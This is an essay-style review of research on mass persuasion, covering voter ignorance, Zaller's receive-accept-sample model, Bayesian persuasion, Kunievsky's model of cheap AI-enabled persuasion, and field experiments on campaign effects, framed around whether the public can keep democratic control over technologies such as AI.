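# Mass persuasion and the democratic control of technology

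## What does it mean to persuade a population against its own interests?

An information campaign is an organised effort to change what many people believe, want or do by controlling the messages, true or false, that reach them. Governments run such campaigns in wartime and in epidemics, companies run them to sell goods or to stop a law, and parties run them before elections. Writers have long disagreed about how much power these campaigns give to whoever pays for them. *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence by two economists (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), traces the pessimistic view to Walter Lippmann, who in 1922 saw citizens as largely at the mercy of persuaders because in a democracy they must judge matters of which they have no direct experience. The survey contrasts his view with those of Edward Bernays, who argued in 1928 that even distorted messages often inform, and Anthony Downs,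 who in 1957 treated political campaigns as an easy source of facts for voters with little reason to seek them out.

In a democracy the public can, in principle, restrict a pesticide, a reactor or an AI system. Some plans for keeping AI under human control depend on the public wanting that control, voting for it and keeping it in force. If a campaign could turn a large population against its own interests, those plans would be weaker than they look. Whether any campaign can do this is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret without defining some terms, and "interests" is the hardest to define.

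### Three tests of interest

People act against their own interests when they do something they would not choose if well informed, or something that damages a measurable good such as their health or income. Researchers can look for evidence of this in the choices informed people make, in later regret, and in measured harm.

Nobody can directly observe what an uninformed person would want if informed, so political scientists estimate it. In the usual method, which Econlib (2008) describes under the name "enlightened preference", researchers use a survey to test people on political facts and record their policy preferences, income, sex, race and party. They then compare well-informed and poorly informed people who are otherwise alike, and treat the difference in their views as the effect of knowledge. The political scientist Larry Bartels applied similar reasoning to American presidential elections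 from 1972 to 1992. He reports in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Irrational Electorate* that actual votes fell well short of matching those that "fully informed" voters would have cast.

The estimate assumes that uninformed people, once informed, would think as their informed counterparts already do. A dispute over the American tax cut of 2001 shows how much this assumption matters. Bartels had attributed the strong public support for the cut to "simple ignorance". Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2005), in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant?"*, objected that well-informed conservatives strongly supported the cut, and that Bartels's result depended on information moving conservatives the same way as liberals. Bartels replied in *Homer Gets a Warm Hug* (2007) that even his critics' analysis implied a fully informed public would have been lukewarm at best, and that the reasons citizens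 give can themselves be misinformed. Both sides may be right. More knowledge would probably have reduced total support, but a given conservative may already have held the view he would have held after a month of study. The test is therefore better at describing a population than at identifying which of its members have been misled.

It also takes people's underlying wants as given. The philosopher Enoch argues that "adaptive preferences", wants that people have fitted to their circumstances, are less than fully autonomous when injustice has shaped them. Someone who has stopped wanting something because it was never available may have no false belief that information could correct. Philosophers also dispute whether satisfying informed wants is what makes a life go well; *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) answers the main objections to that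 view.

Regret is easier to observe. After the Canadian election of 2015, Bol, Blais and Laslier (2018), in *A mixed-utility theory of vote choice regret*, found that 39% of voters were not perfectly happy with their choice but only 4% called it a bad decision, so the measured rate of regret depends heavily on the wording. Regret does seem to be related to the quality of the decision. In surveys after 11 elections in five countries, Blais and Kilibarda (2016), in *Correct Voting and Post-Election Regret*, found less regret among informed voters and among those whose vote matched their own underlying preferences. But a campaign that fools people permanently produces no regret, and a survey in the week after an election is too early for anyone to have felt the effects of a policy. Some people also regret a perfectly informed vote because their side lost.

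Measuring harm is a way to judge whether a campaign worked against people's interests without asking them. By this test, a campaign that led people to fall ill or lose income hurt them, whether or not they know it. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) gives the test a limited role. He would have regulators presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias, but drop the presumption where the choices would make people's lives go worse, for instance by ending them early. But people knowingly trade health and money for other things, so we cannot use income to distinguish a voter whom a campaign has deceived from one who would rather be poorer and live under laws he thinks just.

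### When the charge is really about values

In *What's the Matter with Kansas?* (2004), the journalist Thomas Frank argued that conservatives had used guns, abortion and similar issues to draw working-class Americans into voting against their economic interests. Bartels (2006), in *What's the Matter with What's the Matter with Kansas?*, tested this against half a century of election surveys, defining the working class as white voters without college degrees. Outside the South, their support for Democratic presidential candidates had fallen by one percentage point over that period. Economic issues still mattered most to them. Contrary to Frank's account, most placed themselves closer to the Republicans on economics and closer to the Democrats on abortion and gender roles.

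Judging voters by whether they vote against their financial interests also singles out people whom hardly anyone considers manipulated. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, found that rich Americans with liberal values were over 20 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than poor Americans with conservative values were to vote Republican. If voting against one's financial interests proved manipulation, affluent liberals would be its main victims. A simpler explanation is that their wealth lets them put their values ahead of financial gain.

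The claim that people have been persuaded against their own interests has an older name, "false consciousness", which McCoy provisionally defines as a failure to recognise and act on one's own interests. Anyone who makes this claim has to say what those people's interests are, and can easily substitute their own. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, an essay on voter knowledge, sensibly argues that support for a policy is not evidence of ignorance when well-informed people disagree about its effects. The claim is strongest when a campaign planted a false factual belief, the belief changed what people did, and they themselves would call the result a loss. These conditions fit a smoker who kept smoking because he believed advertising claims that cigarettes were harmless, but not a voter who has heard the arguments and cares more about abortion than about taxes.

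### What a campaign can change

A company that wants to keep a pesticide on the market can try to change people's factual beliefs, such as whether the pesticide causes disease, or their attitudes, such as whether they favour a ban. Without changing either, it can try to change the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to people when they vote or act. Behaviour is a separate target, since people may favour a ban and still buy the product. The company can also try to change what people think others believe. A resident who wrongly thinks her neighbours oppose the ban may keep quiet about supporting it.

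Salience, the weight a person gives an issue, is the easiest of these to overlook. Enke and colleagues measured it separately from opinion. About 1,200 Americans first stated their positions on ten issues, then divided 100 points among those issues according to how much each mattered in choosing a candidate. Health care received an average of 15.4 points, while the issue of affirmative action and minorities received 6.3. Two people who agree on every issue can vote differently because they weigh the issues differently, so a campaign can change someone's vote without changing their opinion on any issue.

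Campaigners also distinguish persuasion, which turns a supporter of the ban into an opponent, from mobilisation, which gets existing opponents to the polls or keeps supporters at home. Mobilisation may produce the same vote count as persuasion without changing anyone's opinion.

To lie is to assert what one believes to be false, while selective truth uses accurate statements chosen to lead the listener to a false conclusion. For example, the company cites three studies that found no disease and omits seven that did. A fact-checker could refute a lie but would find each of the three citations accurate. Because the listener ends up just as wrong, an information campaign is defined by control of the messages, whether or not they are true.

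### How public opinion reaches a technology

According to *On Democracy* (Dahl, 2015), a country is democratic only if its citizens choose their leaders in regular, honest elections and almost no adult is shut out of political life. People must also be free to speak their minds, to organise, and to get news from more than one independent source. Most of these concern how people form opinions and who may organise around them, and only some concern how votes are counted. An information campaign can affect the sources of information without tampering with any ballots.

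Public opinion reaches a technology by several routes, and each of them is exposed to a different kind of campaign.

- An election bundles hundreds of issues into one choice of candidate. A majority can favour strict rules for a technology and never get them, because few people vote on that issue. Salience matters most here.
- A referendum puts one issue to the voters by itself. Attitudes count directly, and so does turnout.
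- Between elections, citizens press legislators through letters, calls, polls and organised groups. A legislator responds to what she believes her constituents want, so a false impression of their views can be enough.
- Regulators write much of the detail. In the United States an agency that proposes a rule must normally invite comments from anyone, and a small number of well-argued submissions can count for more than a large, silent majority.
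- Buyers can refuse a product. This needs no majority and no law, but it fails where the harm falls on people other than the buyer, or where the buyer cannot tell which products contain the thing he objects to.

### Measuring persuasion

The simplest measure is the persuasion effect, the difference in average opinion or behaviour between people who got a message and comparable people who did not, in percentage points. It says how far a campaign moved a group, but it mixes up a weak message with a strong one that few people received. The persuasion rate separates them. It is the share of people reached by a message who change their behaviour because of it, among those not already behaving that way. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

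f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

where T is the group that the campaign targeted and C the comparison group, y is the share of each group that acts in the desired way, e is the share that received the message, and y0 is the share that would have acted anyway. The formula comes from simple accounting. In either group, the people who act are those who would have done so regardless, plus those whom the message both reached and moved: y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0), with f as a fraction. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's and rearranging gives the rate.

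If half the people in one set of towns watch a television channel that nobody in a comparable set can receive, exposure differs by 50 percentage points. Suppose the party the channel favours wins 42% of the vote in the first set and 40% in the second, and 40% would have voted for it anyway. The persuasion rate is then f = 100 × (0.02 / 0.5) × (1 / 0.6), or about 6.7%. Out of every 1,000 people in the towns with the channel, 500 watched, 300 of those were not already supporters, and 20 of the 300 switched.

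A message can have a small overall effect but a high persuasion rate. In an example of DellaVigna and Gentzkow's, mailed reminders raise turnout by one point, but only 10% of the targeted voters received them and 80% would have voted anyway. The reminders therefore persuaded 50% of the people who received them and would not otherwise have voted. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, point out that the distinction matters to whoever runs the campaign, because a message that works on the few people still open to it needs better targeting, while one that fails with most of them needs replacing. An election result, though, depends on the overall effect, which in this example is one additional vote for every hundred targeted voters.

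The rate also looks more exact than it is. The fraction on the left of the formula describes only people who watch because the channel is available, while 1 − y0 describes everybody. If 60% of the viewers in the example already supported the party, the rate among viewers would be 10%, and if 20% did, it would be 5%. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that the usual calculation need not give the rate for any actual population and can exceed 100%; the published version adds that it often overstates the true rate. The data support only a range. Assuming that the message drives nobody away, Jun and Lee's bounds for the example run from 3.3% to about 87% across the whole population. The range is so wide because half the people never watched, and nobody knows how they would have responded. Published persuasion rates are best read as rough estimates of the size of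 an effect.

The same paper also proposes a narrower rate that leaves out mobilisation. The ordinary rate counts an abstainer who turns out for the party and a voter who deserts its rival as the same success. The narrower rate covers only people who would otherwise have voted for someone else, and measures the share who switched to the party.

### Kinds of study, and why effects fade

Most estimates of persuasive effects come from three kinds of study. In a survey experiment, researchers show a message to a random part of a sample and question everyone soon afterwards. Chance alone decides who sees the message, so the groups are comparable, and researchers can test dozens of messages cheaply. But participants are paid to pay attention, so the results show what a message can do to people who take it in. Participants also hear no reply from the other side, and they report opinions, when what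 matters may be votes or purchases.

A field experiment randomly assigns real campaign messages to people in their ordinary lives, many of whom will ignore them. In one that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, a campaign for governor of Texas randomly chose which media markets would get its advertisements early and which late. Turnout is the easiest outcome to study because public records show who voted, so researchers need not rely on people's memory or honesty. How people voted is harder to find out because the ballot is secret. Field experiments also tend to test one more message in a campaign already under way, and researchers cannot randomly assign a country to ten years of propaganda.

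Natural experiments come closer to that. They replace random assignment with an accident, such as the reach of a radio transmitter or, in DellaVigna and Kaplan's study of Fox News, the largely haphazard order in which American cable systems added the channel between 1996 and 2000. They can cover years of exposure across whole towns. But the accident may not be quite random, since the towns that got the channel first may have already differed from the rest, and researchers often have to estimate who watched.

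Any of these studies can also mislead by measuring effects at only one moment. Persuasion effects usually shrink after the messages stop. People forget what they heard. Some messages only bring a consideration to mind without changing any belief, and something else soon replaces it. Opponents answer, and daily experience pulls people back towards the views of those around them. If an effect halves every week, a four-point gain two weeks before polling day shrinks to one point by the time people vote. This is why campaigns spend late, and why an experiment that exposes people to a message once provides little evidence about a source they hear every day. However, a referendum result or a repealed law stays in place after voters have forgotten the advertisements, until somebody gathers the support to reverse it.

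## Why might voters be easy to mislead, and why might they resist?

A voter who studies pesticides for a week before a referendum gives up her own time, yet her vote will almost certainly not change the result. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, used this mismatch to explain political ignorance. In his account, a rational person gathers information only while the next piece is worth more than the time and effort needed to find and absorb it. For a voter, that worth depends on the gain from having the better side win, multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the outcome. Among ten million people who vote as if tossing coins, that chance is about 1 in 4,000. If opinion leans even 51 to 49, it is practically zero. So if the better policy is worth $1,000 to her, voting correctly is worth at most 25 cents, even in the coin-toss case.

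Downs concluded that most citizens do best to rely on information that reaches them without effort, such as from small talk or the car radio. He made exceptions for people who enjoy politics, expect a very close election, or want to influence other voters or the government. Everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate, but citizens get that benefit whether or not they inform themselves, so few do. A pesticide company, by contrast, has a large stake in decisions about its product and can sway many votes at once, so it has good reason to become informed.

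Widespread ignorance makes voters easier to persuade. Downs argued that nobody could change anyone's vote in a perfectly informed electorate. Uncertain voters want facts, so persuaders can sway them without lying, by choosing which facts to present. People who can pay for this persuasion influence more votes than they cast, and politicians who want to stay in office have to take them seriously. Downs thought party ideologies partly protect voters. Those who have no time to compare policies compare ideologies instead, and a party that suddenly drops its ideology loses their trust. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* argues, however, that such shortcuts cannot make up for ignorance and sometimes make it worse.

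Still, an ignorant voter is not necessarily a misled one. She may simply guess, and guesses can go either way.

### When errors cancel out

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much more reliable a majority vote can be than a single voter. Suppose 10,001 people vote independently on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 51% chance of getting it right. On average about 5,101 will do so, and the number typically varies by about 50 in either direction. The majority is wrong only if the number falls about 100 or more below average, so it is right about 98% of the time. If each voter has only a 49% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

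Individual voters are hardly worse in the second case than in the first, but the push of two percentage points ruined the result because it moved everyone in the same direction. Random error does far less damage. Suppose 1,000 of the voters know the right answer and the other 9,001 toss coins. The coin-tossers split almost evenly, so the 1,000 decide the vote and the majority is practically certain to be right, even though nine voters in ten are guessing. If a campaign lowers the coin-tossers' chance of being right from 50% to 43%, the majority will be right only about three times in a thousand.

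The theorem also requires voters to make their mistakes independently, which is hard to reconcile with mass media. If a misleading report reaches everybody on one question in ten and lowers each voter's chance of being right to 45%, the majority will get nearly all of those questions wrong, and ten million voters will do no better than ten thousand. The effort of becoming informed is a less serious problem than Downs's argument suggests, since under some conditions voters who each know very little can still produce a sound majority. The theorem doesn't help with questions where people disagree about values and no answer is right for everyone.

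A persuader therefore aims to make many people err in the same direction. Whether he succeeds depends on which messages people accept and which they reject.

### Receive, accept, sample

The political scientist John Zaller proposed the best-known account of this process in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In his three-step model, most people hold a loose collection of "considerations", or reasons to lean one way or the other, on each issue rather than a finished opinion. They form an answer from these considerations when someone asks.

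1. Receive. People who pay more attention to politics are more likely to come across a message and understand it. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, add the other half of Zaller's claim, that reception also depends on how intense the message is.
2. Accept. People resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a university handout, calls this the resistance axiom. Much of that knowledge consists of elite cues, signals from trusted leaders, parties or experts.
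3. Sample. Asked for an opinion, people average over whichever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list the averaging as a separate response axiom.

The chance that a message changes a voter's mind is the chance that she receives it multiplied by the chance that she then accepts it. Politically aware voters are more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it. Suppose the chances of receiving and then accepting a message are 10% and 80% for an inattentive voter, 50% and 50% for a moderately attentive one, and 90% and 10% for a political enthusiast. Their chances of changing their minds are then 8%, 25% and 9%. Moderately attentive voters are the most likely to change their minds because they hear the message without knowing enough to reject it. A very intense campaign can also reach inattentive voters,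 who are the least resistant.

The difference between one-sided and balanced messages follows from the last step. Suppose a person holds four considerations in favour of a technology and four against, and answers a pollster with whichever comes to mind first. She has a 50% chance of answering in favour. If a campaign gets her to accept four more considerations against, the chance drops to four in twelve, or 33%. If a rival campaign of equal strength adds four in favour, it returns to eight in sixteen, or 50%. She now holds more considerations on both sides, but average opinion has not moved. The campaigns cancel exactly only if opinion starts evenly split. Someone with six considerations in favour and two against has a 75% chance of answering in favour, and four more on each side reduce it to 62.5%, so a losing side can gain just by campaigning as much as its opponent.

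Balanced messages can also polarize people. Attentive conservatives accept the conservative message and reject the liberal one, and attentive liberals do the opposite, so the gap between them widens without showing in the average. Zaller found this pattern in American attitudes to the Vietnam War. While leaders of both parties backed the war, support was highest among the most attentive citizens of every leaning. Once the leaders split, attentive liberals turned against it. He had already described a version of this account, with two opposing message flows, in *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991).

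By this reasoning, the public is easiest to mislead when leaders agree, or when an issue is so new that no party has taken a position and nobody has a cue for resisting. But some of the opinion change the model describes may be shallow. Zaller and Stanley Feldman had used the model to explain why people answer the same survey question differently at different times, and why small changes of wording matter so much (Zaller and Feldman, *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, 1992). A campaign that changes such answers may have changed little else. Two decades later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller defended the core of the model but conceded that the book had concentrated on survey statements that elites can induce. He acknowledged that it had understated opinions that elites cannot easily shape, including some that citizens may be unable to put into words for a pollster.

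### Persuading people who reason correctly

Zaller's citizens are open to influence because they are inattentive. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a persuader can also sway a public that pays attention, reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader wants. Their example is a prosecutor who tries to persuade a judge by choosing which investigation to run, but the same numbers apply to a new technology.

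Suppose the public gives a 30% chance that the technology is safe and will approve it if that chance reaches 50%. Without further evidence, the public rejects it. A campaigner who wants approval may design one safety test. Everyone knows how the test works, and he must report the result truthfully. If he chooses a perfect test, the technology passes 30% of the time, so he wins approval 30% of the time. He can do better with a test that always passes a safe technology and also passes an unsafe one three times in seven. Over 100 such technologies the results would be:

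| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Unsafe (70) | 30 | 40 |

Of the 60 technologies that pass, 30 are safe. A pass therefore raises the public's estimate of the chance that a technology is safe to exactly 50%, and the public approves all 60, half of which are unsafe. The campaigner wins 60% of the time without lying, even though the public understands what he is doing.

He cannot win approval more than 60% of the time. Rational people's beliefs after a test must on average equal their beliefs before it, because if they expected the test to raise their confidence, they would already be more confident. If the chance of approval is A and approval requires a belief of at least 50%, then A × 50% cannot exceed the 30% they began with. In general, the highest possible chance of approval is the starting belief divided by the belief required for approval. A public that demanded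 90% confidence would approve at most a third of the time, and each approval would be much safer. Demanding stronger proof is therefore an effective defence even for people who cannot run their own tests.

The result assumes that the campaigner cannot hide or distort what the test finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow say this is roughly true of health studies commissioned by tobacco companies, because outsiders can see that a study is under way and suppressing its results may harm the company. The assumption fails when companies can run many studies and publish only some. But Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication gives the persuader a larger gain against a rational audience, so 60% remains the ceiling. A campaigner can exceed it only if people reason badly, for instance by forgetting that he chose the test.

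The public makes the right decision about 70 of the 100 technologies, approving 30 safe ones and rejecting 40 unsafe ones. It would also have been right about 70 if it had rejected all of them without a test. So if the public considers approving an unsafe technology as bad as rejecting a safe one, the rigged test leaves it no worse off than having no test, and the public loses only the benefit of a better test.

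A selective study can lead a majority to approve a proposal that every voter expected to lose from. In *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), three voters decide by simple majority on a proposal that will benefit exactly one of them. For example, three towns might vote on a chemical plant. One town will gain 1.1 from the jobs, and the other two will each lose 1 from the pollution. If nobody knows which town will gain, each expects to lose 0.3 on average, so all three vote no. If they all know, the two losers vote no and the plant is still rejected. The plant's promoter therefore commissions a study that identifies one of the losing towns and reveals nothing more. Each of the other two now has an even chance of being the winner and expects to gain 0.05, so they outvote the third. Because this happens whichever losing town the study identifies, the plant is always built, and before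 the result is known each town expects to lose 0.3. Without the study, the towns would have rejected the plant and lost nothing.

A persuader can design a study so that each result wins over a different majority. Alonso and Câmara show that under simple majority rule, such a persuader always leaves a majority of voters no better off than without the information, and sometimes worse off. This can happen even if all voters would agree once they knew the facts. In a related model of elections, Alonso and Câmara (2016) found that an incumbent party backing the majority's candidate gains by designing information that increases disagreement between groups of voters.

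A unanimity rule would protect the three towns, since the promoter would have to convince all of them at once. If voters rank the possible outcomes in the same order and would reject the proposal without persuasion, a majority of them do at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority, because the promoter has to offer better evidence. The voters could instead promise to reject any proposal that comes without a full test, but a majority would want to break that promise once a partial test looked favourable, and a voting rule is harder to break. A supermajority rule protects voters only against changes to the status quo. If the technology is already on sale and the proposal is to restrict it, the rule helps a company that opposes the restriction.

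### What rivals change

Real campaigns usually face opposition. Suppose an opponent in the safety test example can commission a second test after seeing the first result. A pass on the first test leaves the public exactly 50% confident that the technology is safe, just enough for approval, so a second test that usually lowers that confidence slightly would eliminate almost all approvals. The campaigner does better to start with a perfect test, because it leaves the public certain and no later result can change its mind. Approval then falls from 60% back to 30%, and the public approves only safe technologies.

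This outcome requires an opponent who can test whatever he likes. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) finds that more competition tends to bring out more information when every persuader has that freedom. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that without it, competition can either increase or reduce the information disclosed. In a lecture, Kamenica described two firms that would each earn 0.34 if both disclosed information and 0.25 if neither did. If only one disclosed, it would earn 0.20 and its silent rival 0.40. Both therefore stay silent, and a merger between them would leave the public better informed.

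The result is more encouraging when persuaders compete on equal terms for the same customer. In the model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), they disclose more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure. Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment in *Competition in Persuasion* found that a lone persuader used a noisy test and that the people he was persuading followed his advice, much as the theory predicts. Two rivals who spoke in turn revealed more between them than one did alone. Disputes over technology are seldom so even. A manufacturer may be able to pay for ten studies when the people living near its plant can pay for none, and by Downs's reasoning each neighbour has little incentive to start raising the money.

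### The case against gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks worries about mass persuasion wrongly assume that people are gullible. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that if listeners had believed whatever they were told, speakers would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited them, and communication would have died out. He concludes that humans evolved ways to check what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. When they cannot make these checks, they mostly keep their existing beliefs, so Mercier thinks people are more often too stubborn than too credulous.

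Mercier argues from the history of propaganda that it succeeds mainly when it matches what its audience already believes or excuses what they already want to do. Field experiments usually find that political advertising has small effects, which fits his account. He also points out that people can profess a belief without acting on it. Many Americans told pollsters they believed a rumour about a child-abuse ring in a Washington pizzeria, but almost none of them did anything about it.

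This is a strong reply to the claim that repetition can make a population believe anything, but a weaker one to subtler theories. The public in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model is fully vigilant and still approves an unsafe technology 30% of the time. Checking a claim against existing beliefs also does little for people who have no beliefs about the subject, as is usually the case with a new technology, and checking the speaker's interests fails when the speaker has hidden who is paying. Voters also have little reason to make the effort. A buyer who believes a false claim about a used car loses money, whereas a voter who believes one about a pesticide loses almost nothing from her own mistake. Stubbornness can also help a campaign, since a company that wants to keep its product on sale may only need people to doubt a warning.

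Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended the public on different grounds in *The Rational Public* (1992). They examined half a century of American surveys, including more than 1,000 policy questions that pollsters had repeated in the same words. On more than half of these questions, collective opinion had not changed significantly. Where it had, the change was usually an understandable response to events or new information. Individuals gave wavering, uninformed answers, but the wavering was largely random and cancelled out in the average, much as coin-tossers' votes do in Condorcet's theorem.

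Page and Shapiro acknowledged that errors do not cancel out when they all lean one way, and they thought that governments had misled the American public, above all in foreign affairs, where officials control much of the information. Bartels's comparison of actual votes with those of hypothetical "fully informed" voters is evidence that errors lean one way in ordinary elections too. Stability is also limited evidence that the public is right, because an opinion can be steady and wrong for decades, particularly if the same sources keep supplying it. The surveys do show that the public does not change its mind with every campaign. Anyone who wants to move collective opinion a long way on a familiar issue should expect to need time, and probably favorable events.

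### If persuasion became cheap

These theories treat persuasion as a contest over one decision. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, instead models how a ruling elite would shape public opinion over many years if AI made doing so much cheaper. In each period, the elite prefers one of two policies and needs the support of half the public to enact it. Its preference may change from one period to the next. The elite can pay to shift opinion, but the cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10.

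Kunievsky proves that when a single elite is in power, any change it makes to public opinion is towards an even split, an effect he calls the "polarization pull". An even split makes it easier for the elite to change policy later. If 90% of the public supports today's policy and the elite wants the opposite next year, it has to change the minds of 40% of the population. If the public is evenly split, it needs to persuade only a few people. Cheaper persuasion makes the elite move opinion towards the even split faster.

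When two elites with opposite aims alternate in power, an evenly split public is as easy for one to sway as for the other. Suppose that winning a policy is worth 1 and that moving a share x of the public costs 25x². Moving 20% then costs exactly 1, so a rival will not pay to overturn a majority of 70% or more. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". The lock is only partial because the elite that created it may itself want the other policy next time. At this cost, rivalry can produce a more united public. But if persuasion becomes four times cheaper, the safe majority rises from 70% to 90%, and if the cost falls far enough below that, the rival can afford to overturn even a unanimous public. In Kunievsky's simulations of long rivalries, opinion drifts towards an even split once costs are low enough, because neither side can lock anything in.

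"Polarization" here means that the public divides evenly on a question, whether or not the two halves hate each other. The pull toward polarization also depends on the elite not knowing what it will want next. A manufacturer that will always want its product to stay legal doesn't need the flexibility of an evenly divided public. If it faces a rival, it should aim for a semi-lock, a majority too large to overturn.

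The larger assumption is that persuaders can change public opinion if they spend enough. Kunievsky says plainly that he is studying what persuaders would aim for, not whether they succeed, and in his model only the cost of persuasion protects citizens. If Mercier is right, that cost is high wherever people can check a message against experience or settled beliefs, and cheaper messages will not lower it much. The cost may already be low for a new technology, because people have neither experience of it nor settled beliefs about it.

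## How much do advertising, canvassing and online operations change opinions?

Field experiments on changing voters' minds are most common in American elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine new studies of canvassing. Its best estimate of these methods' effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero.

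In the earlier studies, contact within two months of polling day changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from −0.29 to 0.55. At the average, a campaign wins over about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, and at the top of the range about one in 175.

Face-to-face conversation has the best record of increasing turnout, but earlier studies were too imprecise to settle whether it also changes minds. To find out, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO union federation, during the 2015 and 2016 campaigns. The group first recruited voters by mail for online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that they would be unlikely to connect the surveys with a later visit. Canvassers then visited them with either a political script or a placebo script on another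 subject, assigned at random. The political script asked which issue mattered most to the voter and described the candidates' records on it. The researchers compared only people who had answered the door, so they knew that the political message had been delivered. In the four experiments that measured opinion during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was about a quarter of a point in the opposite direction to the one intended, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

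Poor canvassing does not explain this. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, and it raised turnout by nearly two points in North Carolina in 2016.

### Early effects and unusual candidates

Kalla and Broockman did find effects in two uncommon circumstances. The first is contact long before the election, if researchers measure the effect straight away. The table shows how the effect on support, in percentage points, changed over time in four campaigns, including the television experiment in the Texas governor's race. Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant.

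| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington State legislature, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

The early gains disappeared, within a week in the Texas case, and the same methods no longer had even an immediate effect near polling day. In Zaller's terms, voters start with few considerations about the candidates, but by autumn, news coverage has given them many more and reminded them which party each candidate belongs to. Most survey experiments take place outside the period near polling day and measure opinion immediately, which helps explain why they find effects that field experiments do not.

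The other circumstance is an election in which a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign works hard to find voters who would object to it. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to identify those who shared its views. Many of them did not know that the Republican incumbent disagreed with them. The group mailed these people information about his record, and support moved by 3.9 points. The mailing persuaded people by informing them, and by the test of informed choice it probably served their interests. The approach is hard to copy because most voters never answer surveys and few incumbents disagree so strongly with their own supporters.

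### Votes without a party label

Campaigns persuade more people when voters can't choose by party. In studies of ballot measures, campaign contact shifted the vote by an average of 3.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 5.0. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, the average was 4.5 points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. The evidence for primaries is therefore weaker than Kalla and Broockman's phrase "clear significant effects" suggests.

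A party label is an elite cue that almost every American voter understands. A Democrat who learns that the Republican candidate has a good record on schools still has her other reasons to vote Democratic. Those reasons conflict less often than they once did, because Americans' views on different issues increasingly line up with their party. Without the label, most of what she knows about the choice may come from a leaflet. Competition between campaigns is not enough to explain the difference, since nearly all the primaries and ballot measures in these studies were hard-fought too.

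In one of the North Carolina experiments, canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, with no detectable effect, and then left them leaflets about other contests. Among these same voters, support for the candidate Working America endorsed rose by roughly nine points in a state Supreme Court race where candidates ran without party labels. The margin of error is wide, and some people may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey, so the effect on actual votes was probably smaller.

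A referendum on a new technology looks more like these contests than like a presidential election, so the zero effect may not apply to it. We also don't know how long the three-point effect lasts, because all the experiments on ballot measures took place close to polling day.

### What advertisements add

American campaigns spend more on television than on anything else, but field experiments on television are rare because they are expensive. Most of the evidence comes from showing advertisements to people in surveys. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran experiments of this kind in 29 weeks between March and November 2016 (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, 2020). They randomly assigned 34,000 Americans to watch real presidential advertisements, 49 in all, or an advertisement for car insurance. Over 59 comparisons, the average advertisement moved a candidate's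 rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice was not statistically significant.

A small average can conceal large effects that run in opposite directions, so the study also checked for those. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, independents responded much as partisans did, and people in battleground states, who see far more political advertising, responded about as much as people elsewhere. A few individual results looked dramatic. If journals had published only the statistically significant ones, readers would have seen four large effects, three of them in the opposite direction to the one intended, and theorists could have come up with an explanation for each.

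*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses every relevant test that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns ran through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020, so selective publication cannot have distorted its results. There were 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below presidential level and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. As usual with survey experiments, the effects in ordinary life are almost certainly smaller.

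Advertisements were often 50% more or less effective than the average, but hardly anyone could have predicted which ones would do better. Research assistants coded each advertisement for features that scholars and consultants consider important, such as tone, messenger, emotional appeal and use of facts. The features associated with success in one election were mostly not associated with it in the next. A campaign therefore has to make several advertisements and test them to find the better ones.

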